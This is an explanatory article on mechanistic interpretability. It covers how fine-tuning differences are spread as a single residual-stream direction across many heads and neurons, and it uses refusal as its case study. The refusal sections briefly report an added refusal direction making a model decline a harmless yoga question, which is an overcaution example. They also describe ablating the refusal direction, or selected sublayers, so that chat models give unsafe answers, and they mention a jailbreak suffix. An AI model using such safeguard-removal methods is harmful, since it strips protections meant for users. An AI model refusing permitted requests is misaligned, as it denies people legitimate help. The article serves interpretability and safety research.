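# Behavioral differences between models carried by a direction spread across many components

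## Directions, components and the difference between two models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Two versions of the same model can behave differently. For example, one may refuse to explain how to make explosives while the other complies, or one may adopt a persona that the other never shows. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behavior, tries to explain such differences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call comparing two models in this way model diffing. It has often found a single direction in the network's internal activations that summarises the behavioral difference, although many parts of the network each contribute a small part of that direction.

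The two versions usually come from the same original model. A base model is a network trained only to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune with less compute. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference training on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. Researchers also fine-tune models to have a known odd behavior, such as giving reckless financial advice, and call the results model organisms.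 Because they know the behavior in advance, they can use these models to test methods for finding differences.

### The residual stream and the parts that write to it

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, networks built as a stack of layers in which each layer has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. At every token position the network carries a vector, a list of numbers, from the bottom of the stack to the top. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many of these studies use, the list has 4,096 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each sublayer adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum:

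residual stream after layer L = embedding + all attention outputs up to layer L + all MLP outputs up to layer L

No component overwrites the sum, so a vector that layer 3 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a component in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove vectors this way.

The sublayer outputs can be split into smaller terms. An attention sublayer consists of heads that work in parallel. For the current position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can see, takes the weighted average of vectors extracted from those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Most code stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products.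 Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream.

An MLP sublayer is made up of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a single number, the neuron's activation a. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is an output vector that stays the same for every input. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for the gated MLPs of the Llama family, where a comes from a more elaborate formula but w is still a fixed row of the weight matrix. So a single neuron can change the residual stream only along one line, while a head's output can fall anywhere in a subspace that typically has 64 or 128 dimensions.

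A component here is any part of the model that writes to the residual stream: an attention head, an MLP neuron, or a whole attention or MLP sublayer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. In total, 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons write to a vector of 4,096 numbers. That is over a hundred components per dimension, so their outputs must overlap.

Layer normalisation is a complication because it rescales a transformer's residual stream before each sublayer uses it. For a given input, this is little more than multiplying by a number, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights.

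### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

A direction is a vector of length one in the residual stream. The projection of an activation x on a direction r is the dot product r·x, which measures how far x extends along r. Much work on directions assumes that for some concepts this projection tracks how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard that assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

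Researchers commonly find a direction by difference-in-means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

d = mean of x over harmful inputs − mean of x over harmless inputs

They did this at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, and kept the direction that performed best on held-out prompts. They found that this direction, scaled to length one, controls refusal in 13 chat models.

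Everything in that calculation happens inside one model. The other contrast holds the input fixed and changes the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines the activation difference at a given layer and token position as

δ = x in the fine-tuned model − x in the original model, on the same text

A difference-in-means vector found in a fine-tuned model may also be present in the original model, so finding one doesn't show that the two models differ. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors between true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B and separately in its chat version, and the two pointed in nearly the same direction. The base model's vector could also be used to steer the chat model. On statements about cities, adding or subtracting it shifted the chat model's true-or-false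 answers with a score of 0.90, where 1 would be a complete reversal, and the chat model's own vector scored 0.88. Someone who looked only at the chat model might credit fine-tuning with a truthfulness direction that pretraining had already produced.

Simple algebra connects the two contrasts. If both models process the same two sets of inputs, then

d in the fine-tuned model − d in the original = mean of δ over harmful inputs − mean of δ over harmless inputs

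Fine-tuning thus changes a difference-in-means vector only to the extent that it shifts activations differently on the two sets of inputs. If it adds the same vector to every activation, δ equals that vector everywhere and d does not change. Such constant shifts do occur. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged δ over the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding this average to the activations of model organisms made them write text resembling their fine-tuning data. The shift may be peculiar to narrow training, however, since mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning set removed most of it.

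The activation difference contains everything fine-tuning changed, including changes in tone, format and topic that are unrelated to the behavior of interest. Neither contrast shows whether the model's output depends on the resulting vector.

### Testing whether a direction or a component matters

Three interventions address that question. Each alters activations while the model runs and records what happens to the output.

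Directional ablation removes an activation's projection on a direction r:

x′ = x − (r·x) r

A toy residual stream with four entries, x = (3, 1, 2, 0), has a projection of 3 on r = (½, ½, ½, ½). Ablation therefore subtracts 3r = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and leaves (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5), whose projection on r is zero. Arditi and colleagues ablate r at all layers and token positions so that no later component can restore it. If the behavior disappears, the model needed the direction to produce it. They also prove that removing r from the output of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream gives the same result. Because ablation removes every component's contribution along r at once, it doesn't show which components mattered.

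Activation addition goes the other way:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a difference-in-means vector, or some other vector along the direction, and α sets its strength. Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer where they found it, at all token positions. If the behavior then appears on inputs that do not normally trigger it, the direction is enough to produce it. This does not show that the model ordinarily produces the behavior this way. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector can affect several features at once or change the output through a pathway the model does not otherwise use.

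Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to see the normal answer, "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where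 it processes the landmark.

Cross-model patching keeps the prompt and changes the model. The experimenter runs the base and the fine-tuned model on the same text and copies an activation from the fine-tuned run into the base run. The usual measure is the share of the gap between the models that the copy closes:

share recovered = (patched base score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

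A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that it closed the gap. Sun and colleagues patch single heads and neurons, and score each run by how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer lines up with a direction for instruction-following. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches a whole layer at a time between a base model and a preference-tuned one, and scores each patch by how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one. A high share should be interpreted carefully in both experiments. When Sun and colleagues copy a head's activation from the fine-tuned model, the copy also reflects the earlier components that fed into that head, so a head can score well by passing on a change that arose elsewhere.

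It is also possible to patch only along chosen directions. For a single direction r the base activation becomes

x′ = x(base) + [r·(x(fine-tuned) − x(base))] r

which gives it the fine-tuned model's projection on r and leaves the rest alone. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) did this at layer 18 with the 16 leading directions of the difference between two models, and the base model reached about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying another set of coordinates, ones tied to a Fourier pattern in the activations, barely helped: accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%. In this case the change that mattered took up a few dimensions, more than one but far fewer than the width of the residual stream.

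### Bases, and which of them the network fixes

Whether a change looks concentrated or spread out depends partly on the axes used to describe it. A basis is a set of such axes. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the four-entry residual stream by (1, 1, 1, 1). Every entry changes, and by the same amount, so the change appears to be everywhere. Now describe the same space with four new perpendicular axes:

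- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

On these axes the shift is (2, 0, 0, 0). It is the same vector, still of length 2, but it now lies along one axis. Rotation can also spread a feature out. If a feature lies along a single axis of a 4,096-entry stream, a random rotation will typically put about one sixty-fourth of its length on each coordinate.

The nonlinear function in a network acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the computation. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Interpretability researchers therefore say that neurons have a privileged basis, meaning that the network itself determines which axes to use.

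The residual stream has no preferred axes, at least in theory, since components only multiply it by matrices or add to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument for an MLP block F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear function. If we rotate the stream by a matrix Q, so that x becomes Qx, we can compensate by replacing W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. Because QᵀQ is the identity, the rotation cancels before it reaches σ, every neuron receives the same input as before, and the block's output is QF(x), the old output in the new axes. Doing the same to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream changes the coordinates but not the function the model computes. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate large language models so that they run at low numerical precision. The exception is the older form of layer normalisation,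 which subtracts the mean of the entries and so singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, does not subtract the mean.

The coordinates of trained models are not arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them took extreme values in a typical layer, which would almost never happen in a randomly oriented residual stream. They then rotated all the weights of a version with RMSNorm, and its prediction error hardly changed, so the model did not depend on its special coordinates. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on which axes the weights are stored in. Later experiments in *Understanding and Minimising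 Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) support this explanation, showing that large adaptive step sizes of this per-coordinate kind were crucial for the extreme values to appear.

Rotation also explains when one model's activations can be subtracted from another's. Nothing makes two models trained from separate random starts share axes, so the subtraction would be meaningless. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, so the axes still roughly correspond. However, Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, which then looks like a new one.

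The number of coordinates that a change touches is not very informative, because it depends on how the residual stream is rotated. Rotation doesn't affect the number of components that write the change, because every head's and neuron's output rotates with the stream and keeps the same projection on the rotated direction. Suppose a chat model differs from its base model by a shift along one direction, and a thousand heads and neurons each write a thousandth of that shift. The difference can be described exactly either as one vector in the residual stream or as a list of a thousand components, which has no natural cutoff because they all contribute equally. This leaves open which description should be used to say where the difference is located.

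## How many small contributions add up to one direction

Because the residual stream is a sum, a shift in the stream is also a sum of shifts in what the components write. Let r be such a shift, kept at its full length: either a difference-in-means vector or an average activation difference between two models. Let r_c be the same difference computed on the output of component c alone. Adding up r_c over all the components below that layer gives r, and the contribution of component c is

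a_c = (r_c · r) / |r|²

Each component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the total r, divided by r · r. The contributions sum to one because the outputs sum to r. Suppose three components write (3, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, 1). Their total is r = (4, 0), and their contributions are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. The second entries cancel in the total, so they don't affect the contributions.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to refusal in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, treating each whole attention or MLP sublayer as one component. The contributions sum to one only if every component is included. The sublayers they selected as sufficient for steering refusal contributed 50–63% of r, and the rest came from many small writes by the other sublayers.

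For a single MLP neuron the comparison between two models takes a simple form. Write the neuron's activation as m, to keep it apart from the contribution a_c, and its output vector as w. With primes for the values after training, the neuron's shift along r is

Δ = (m′w′ − mw) · r / |r|

and dividing once more by |r| gives its contribution. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, use this form, with the subtraction reversed, to compare models before and after preference training. They take their direction from a classifier of toxic text rather than from the shift itself, so their projections add up to the MLPs' total movement along that direction and not to one.

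The change in what a neuron writes has two sources:

m′w′ − mw = (m′ − m)w + m′(w′ − w)

The first term is a change in activation along the old output vector, and the second is a change in the output vector. Yang, Sondej and colleagues treat the second as negligible because every output vector had a cosine of 0.99 with its earlier version. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) But a cosine of 0.99 allows a sideways change of 14% of the vector's length, and the average activation shift ranged from 0.66% to 16.71% across models, so the cosine alone doesn't show which term is larger.

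### A thousand weakly aligned neurons

Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the output of each of 1,000 neurons by 0.02 along r and by 0.2 at right angles to it, and that the sideways parts point in independent random directions. Each neuron's shift is then almost entirely unrelated to r:

cosine of one shift with r = 0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.10

The parts along r all have the same sign, so they add up to 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. The sideways parts mostly cancel. The squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths plus all the dot products between pairs, and for independent random directions those dot products average zero. The sideways total is therefore about √1,000 × 0.2 ≈ 6.3, which gives

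cosine of the total with r = 20 / √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 0.95

The aligned part grows with N, the number of neurons, and the random part with √N:

| Neurons | Total along r | Total sideways | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.995 |

A researcher who ranked these neurons by their alignment with r would still notice them. In a residual stream of 4,096 entries, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.10 stands out. If each neuron instead moved by only 0.002 along r, with the same sideways shift, its cosine would be 0.01, which is within the range of chance. But the total from 100,000 such neurons would still have a cosine of 0.95 with r, and Llama-3.1-8B has more than four times that many neurons. A direction can therefore be clear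 in the residual stream even when no single neuron looks related to it.

The result depends on the sideways parts being independent. If they all leaned towards some second direction s, their sum would grow with N as well, and the total would lie mostly along s.

The contributions sum to one even when the components have nothing in common, so that sum is not evidence of shared movement. A thousand random shifts of length 0.2 add up to a total about 6.3 long, and each contributes a thousandth of it on average. A better sign of shared movement is the ratio of the total's length to the length expected from independent shifts, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. In the thousand-neuron example, the total is about 21 long and the expected length is 6.4, so the total is 3.3 times as long as expected by chance.

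### Counting the contributors

One number often stands in for the whole list of contributions, the effective number of contributors:

N_eff = (Σ|a_c|)² / Σ a_c²

If N components contribute equally it is N, and if a single component contributes everything it is 1. In between it can mislead. Take one attention head that contributes half of r and 500 neurons that share the other half, at 0.001 each:

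N_eff = 1² / (0.5² + 500 × 0.001²) = 1 / 0.2505 ≈ 4

Deleting the head's contribution would leave half the direction in place, spread equally over 500 neurons, and it takes the head and 450 of those neurons to account for 95% of r. N_eff is still about four, though no group of four components exists in this model, because squaring the shares makes the head's share dominate the denominator and leaves the neurons with almost no effect on it. A cumulative curve, with the components ranked by contribution, would reveal the long tail that N_eff does not show.

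Even for the same model, the effective number also depends on what counts as one component. The thousand neurons in the earlier example have an effective number of 1,000 when each neuron is a component. If each MLP sublayer is a component instead, the number is 20 when the neurons are spread evenly over 20 sublayers and 1 when they are all in one sublayer. A count of sublayers, such as the one Siu and colleagues give for refusal, therefore can't be compared directly with a count of neurons.

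Grouping can also raise the effective number when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose two neurons in one layer contribute 10 and −9.9, and one neuron in each of nine other layers contributes 0.1. The effective number is 2.2 when counted by neuron but 10 when counted by layer. The two large contributions nearly cancel, so their layer's total is only 0.1 and it looks no more important than the others.

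### Why training might align the contributions

Small contributions add up to a clear direction when they are aligned, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why they would be aligned. A possible reason is the way training computes its updates, though this is not established and the measurements only partly support it.

Training lowers a loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, by moving each weight against the gradient of that loss. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, write the gradient as a sum over tokens:

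gradient of W = Σ g_t h_tᵀ

Here h_t is the matrix's input at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, a vector in the residual stream. A plain gradient step of size η then changes the matrix's output on any input h by

ΔW h = −η Σ (h_t · h) g_t

which is a weighted mixture of the vectors g_t. Whatever the input, the change can only point where those gradients point.

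The next step is to compare the gradients that reach different layers. A layer adds its output F(x) to the stream, so the stream after it is x + F(x). Working backwards, the chain rule gives

g before the layer = g after the layer + Jᵀ(g after the layer)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The first term is an exact copy, which exists because of the residual connection. If the second term is small, neighbouring layers receive almost the same g. On inputs similar to the training examples, where h_t · h is mostly positive, one step then pushes all of them to write along −g. A 32-layer transformer has 64 sublayers that write to the stream. Identical pushes would add up to 64 times a single push, and independent ones to only 8 times.

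Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, compared random and correlated contributions in a simple linear network with residual connections and L layers. They scaled it so that before training each layer adds a random vector of size about 1/√L. These vectors are independent, so their sum has a size of about 1. One gradient step changes each layer's output by only about 1/L, but the changes are highly correlated, so they also add up to about 1. With 100 layers, changes of 0.01 per layer therefore add up to about as much as random outputs of 0.1 per layer. Their full theory covers layers with a single weight matrix, and they found that it breaks down for layers with several, as in transformers. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) reports that how strongly to scale down each layer's output at initialization depends on how the layers' parameters are correlated,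 as well as on depth.

*Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether small contributions add up to one direction. The team trained low-rank adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for mathematics, code, instruction-following and commonsense questions, and split each update into output directions ranked by strength. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the leading direction was similar from layer to layer. Within a layer, the attention and MLP updates shared much of their output space, far more than the overlap of about 0.004 expected by chance. These results support a shared line, but not that the contributions along it add up, because the similarity measure ignores sign. Two layers pushing in opposite directions along the same line would count as perfectly aligned.

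Ruscio and Thompson measured the gradients arriving at the writing matrices during supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that 50 of the 2,048 dimensions held 55–59% of the variance. The gradients therefore favour a few directions, but the argument holds only if different layers favour the same ones. The optimiser may also reduce this concentration. In their experiments on the query and key matrices, which read from the stream to set attention weights, Adam's per-weight step sizes roughly halved the concentration in the raw gradient.

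A more serious difficulty comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Their model, Qwen3-8B, can either write out its reasoning before answering or answer without a separate reasoning stage. They trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in the second mode. Its activations moved towards the reasoning mode, and the shift along the direction between the two modes was 56% of the distance between them. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, with input x before training and x′ after, they split the change in output into two terms:

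change in output = W(x′ − x) + ΔW x′

More than 99% of the shift along the direction came from the original weights acting on a changed input, and the rest came from the weight updates themselves. Deleting the part of these matrices' updates that wrote into an eight-dimensional subspace containing the direction barely changed accuracy on competition problems, which was 0.435 without that part and 0.431 with it. Accuracy before training was 0.189.

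The gradient argument concerns the second term, so in this model it explains almost none of the shift directly. Zhu and colleagues add that such a split is what one would expect whenever a small update spreads its effects through a large network. The first term also includes changes made within the same layer. An MLP has an input matrix W₁ and an output matrix W₂ with a nonlinear function φ between them, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the effect of small updates to both. To first order it is

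ΔW₂ φ(W₁h) + W₂ D ΔW₁ h

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of φ at each neuron. Only the first part changes what the neurons write when active. The second changes how active they are, and their old output vectors carry that change into the stream.

This suggests another explanation for the many small contributions. Pretraining may already have given many components output vectors that point partly along r. If fine-tuning then changes an input they all share, their outputs shift together along r, even though their own weights have hardly changed. Many components would then contribute even if the change that caused the shift were small and local.

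Changing a single layer can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, then tested whether it could report that tendency. An adapter on the MLP of layer 22 alone worked as well as adapters on every layer. They compared the vectors this adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all lay along a single line. Ruscio and Thompson found a similar result when they restricted adapters by matrix type. Adapting only the writing matrices reduced the loss by 0.244, compared with 0.248 for adapting every type. When training spreads a change over the whole network, this may simply be because every matrix was trainable.

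### What the contributions leave out

The formula for a_c is exact for the residual stream itself, but each sublayer reads a normalised copy, so a component can weaken the signal without writing anything along the direction. For example, a stream of length 10 with a projection of 3 on the direction has a normalised projection of 0.3. If a component adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to both the stream and the direction, its contribution is zero, but the stream's length rises to 14.1 and the normalised projection falls by 30%, to 0.21. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) splits a model's output scores into contributions by applying the normalisation scale of the actual run to every component, and the contributions add up to the true scores with an error of at most 0.0001. The sum is correct for that run, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a component were removed, since the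 scale would then change.

Wang and colleagues note that Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream. A neuron's contribution to the stream therefore depends on every other neuron in its layer, and is not exactly its activation times its output vector.

A component's contribution also includes only what it writes directly. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes how later components can read, transform or amplify a signal. Suppose head A contributes 0.2 of the shift along a direction, and this causes head B to contribute the other 0.8. Patching A alone into the original model produces the whole shift, because B responds to A's output. Patching B alone produces 0.8 of the shift. The two patching effects sum to 1.8 because both include what B wrote.

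Zhu and colleagues patched one head at a time from the trained model into the original and measured the shift three quarters of the way up the network. One head in the 8B model produced 44% of the full shift. But the separate effects of all the heads they tried summed to 2.5 times the full shift in that model, 1.7 times in a 4B model and −0.4 times in a 1.7B model. Patching effects therefore can't be treated as shares of the full shift, and the 44% from one head doesn't imply that the others account for 56%.

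Even when all the effects are direct, shifts with opposite signs can make a small share of neurons appear to account for the whole change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that 52–58% of neurons moved against the toxicity direction after preference training, while the rest moved along it. If 550 of 1,000 neurons shift by −0.02 along a direction and 450 shift by +0.02, the gross change, which ignores signs, is 20, and the net change is −2. The first group contributes 5.5 times the net change and the second −4.5 times. Any 100 neurons from the first group add up to the net change, so a researcher could truthfully report that 10% of the neurons account for all of it. Each of the other 900 neurons shifted just as far, but their shifts cancel out.

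The behavior may switch abruptly once the projection onto the direction passes some threshold, so a component's share of the direction can't be treated as its share of the behavior. Siu and colleagues found two MLP sublayers in Qwen3-4B whose outputs oppose the refusal direction, yet leaving either one out of the set they steered made it harder to stop the model from refusing.

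## Refusal: one direction and the components that write it

Refusal is a good test case because researchers have studied both the single vector in the residual stream and the components that write it. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do so with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".

### What happens when the direction is removed or added

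Arditi and colleagues found a difference-in-means vector for each of 13 open-weight chat models and tested it on new prompts. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark. Ablating the vector's direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

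They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase from a fixed list. An answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless, so they also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

Ablation did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics stayed within 1.5 points of the unmodified model's. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics on which chat models are often cautious.

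Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim to know what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. There may also be several refusal directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues report that the direction is also present in base models.

The team had first looked for components. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that previewed their paper, describes how they used activation patching and related methods to find heads and neurons that contribute to refusal. They found the rough outlines of a circuit, a set of components that together compute a behavior, but "struggled to use this to gain significant insight into refusal", and then switched to directions. The search for components may have given little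 insight because, as a footnote suggests, fine-tuning seems to push activations towards existing subspaces more than it builds new circuits. A behavior learned only in fine-tuning may therefore have no compact circuit of its own. This was a guess, but it fits the later finding of Zhu and colleagues that the original weights produced over 99% of the shift along a trained direction.

The paper contains one experiment on components, run on the smallest of the 13 models. Arditi and colleagues projected the output of every attention head onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that wrote most along it. They then appended a nonsensical string that stops this model from refusing. With the string added, the eight heads wrote much less along the direction, and their attention moved from the instruction to the string. The experiment covered only one model and one string, and it didn't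 measure how much of the direction these heads account for.

A later blog post, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, divides refusal into three stages. Early layers assess the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into text. The post examines the first stage in Gemma-2-2B using learned features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. When the prompt was a harmless request for a strategy for hugging someone, the early features with the strongest influence on the refusal direction concerned sexual content and sexual violence. Adding either one made the model refuse, and the refusal mentioned the corresponding concern. When the prompt was a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, one of the influential features concerned infectious disease. The post covers only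 three handmade prompts, but they suggest that different kinds of harm feed into the same direction. That would be one reason many components write along it.

### A search for the circuit in a small model

In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan looked for the components that produce refusal in Gemma 2B, a chat model with 18 layers and eight heads per layer. The main experiments used three pairs of instructions that differ in one word, such as a plan to start a gang or a business. Tan scored refusal as the model's output score for the token "I", which usually begins this model's refusals, minus the average score of all other tokens. This measure was about 25 on the harmful instructions and 18 on the harmless ones. The harmless figure is high because "I" also starts many ordinary sentences, so only the gap of 7 reflects refusal.

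Tan first patched one sublayer at a time, replacing its output on a harmful instruction with its output on the harmless twin. This barely changed the score. Tan then patched sublayers in groups, each made up of all the attention sublayers or all the MLPs in the early, middle or late layers, at one of two token positions. Patching four of these twelve groups moved the score at least halfway to the harmless level. Tan attributes this to many sublayers each writing a little of the direction, and to later sublayers partly making up for a missing one.

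Another possible explanation was that the score stays flat until the projection on the refusal direction crosses a threshold. Tan tested this by fixing the projection at values from 0 to 12, and the score rose smoothly, roughly in a straight line. The written answers were less gradual. Clear refusals appeared at a projection of about 6, while the normal value was about 4 on harmless instructions and 11 on harmful ones. If these figures are right, an intervention on a harmful instruction has to remove most of the gap before the answer changes:

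(11 − 6) / (11 − 4) ≈ 0.71

A sublayer that writes a tenth of the gap would therefore seem irrelevant to anyone who removed only that sublayer and read the answers. The figures are rough because Tan found the threshold by reading sample answers.

Tan also found that eight of the 48 heads in the middle layers attended strongly from the end of the prompt to the word that differed within each pair. Patching these eight from the harmless run into the harmful one moved the score 90% of the way to the harmless level. Patching them in the other direction moved it 70% of the way to the harmful level, though the model then refused only one of the three harmless instructions. Most of this 70% shift disappeared when Tan also patched five heads that attend to the preceding token, so the two sets of heads seem to have opposing effects.

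The eight heads did not explain refusal on ordinary prompts. On a large and varied set of instructions, patching them still changed the score, but the model refused harmful requests as often as before. Tan suspects that the heads matter only when the decisive word comes at the end of the instruction, as it does in all three pairs. When prompts are this similar, the heads that carry information from that word will recover most of the score, even if other components take part in refusal more generally. Tan calls the study "a largely negative result" and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists.

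### How many sublayers are enough

Siu and colleagues used larger units and more models. They tested how many sublayers they had to remove the refusal direction from to match the effect of removing it from the residual stream. In each of four chat models, they chose the layer where ablation had the strongest effect and considered everything that writes to the stream before it, which includes the embedding and all earlier attention and MLP sublayers. They then ablated the direction only from the outputs of a chosen set of these components. They measured the effect as the share of 512 harmful test prompts whose answers a classifier model labeled harmful.

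The 39 sublayers have over 500 billion subsets, too many to try, so they started from the full set and dropped one sublayer at a time. They first dropped those that made little difference to the projection, then those that made little difference to the answers, and stopped when dropping any other sublayer would have lost more than five percentage points.

| Model | Upstream sublayers, with embedding | Selected | Attention + MLP | Effect kept | Excluded sublayers alone |
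|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 27 | 13 (48%) | 5 + 8 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 11 (38%) | 2 + 9 | 97% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 (28%) | 4 + 7 | 91% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35 | 10 (29%) | 2 + 8 | 101% | 17.8% |

The "effect kept" column compares ablating the selected set with ablating at a single point in the residual stream, so it can exceed 100%. As a check on the selection, the last column shows the effect of ablating only the excluded sublayers. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini this had almost no effect, so the selected set was sufficient and hard to replace. In Qwen3-4B it had about a third of the effect. Siu and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2 encode refusal more redundantly.

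The selected sets are also not unique. At the start of the search, leaving out any single sublayer made almost no difference in any of the models, much as in Tan's patching experiments. At more than half of the steps, at least two sublayers were practically tied for removal. Siu and colleagues repeated the search, breaking these ties at random, and found that 8 to 12 sublayers were selected every time, while another 3 to 9 were selected only some of the time.

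They also varied the stopping rules, which gave sets containing 20% to 56% of the upstream sublayers. When they required the first stage of the search to preserve only 90% of the change in projection instead of 95%, the share of harmful answers fell by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models. This contradicts their claim that the effect is stable to within about five points across these settings.

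### Half the direction, nearly all the effect

The selected sublayers write only 50–63% of the refusal direction, yet ablating them produces 88–101% of the effect. This may be because refusal has a threshold, like the one in Tan's sample answers, and the model stops refusing well before the whole signal is gone. Another possible reason is that ablating an early sublayer changes the input to later ones, so even later sublayers that weren't ablated may write less along the direction.

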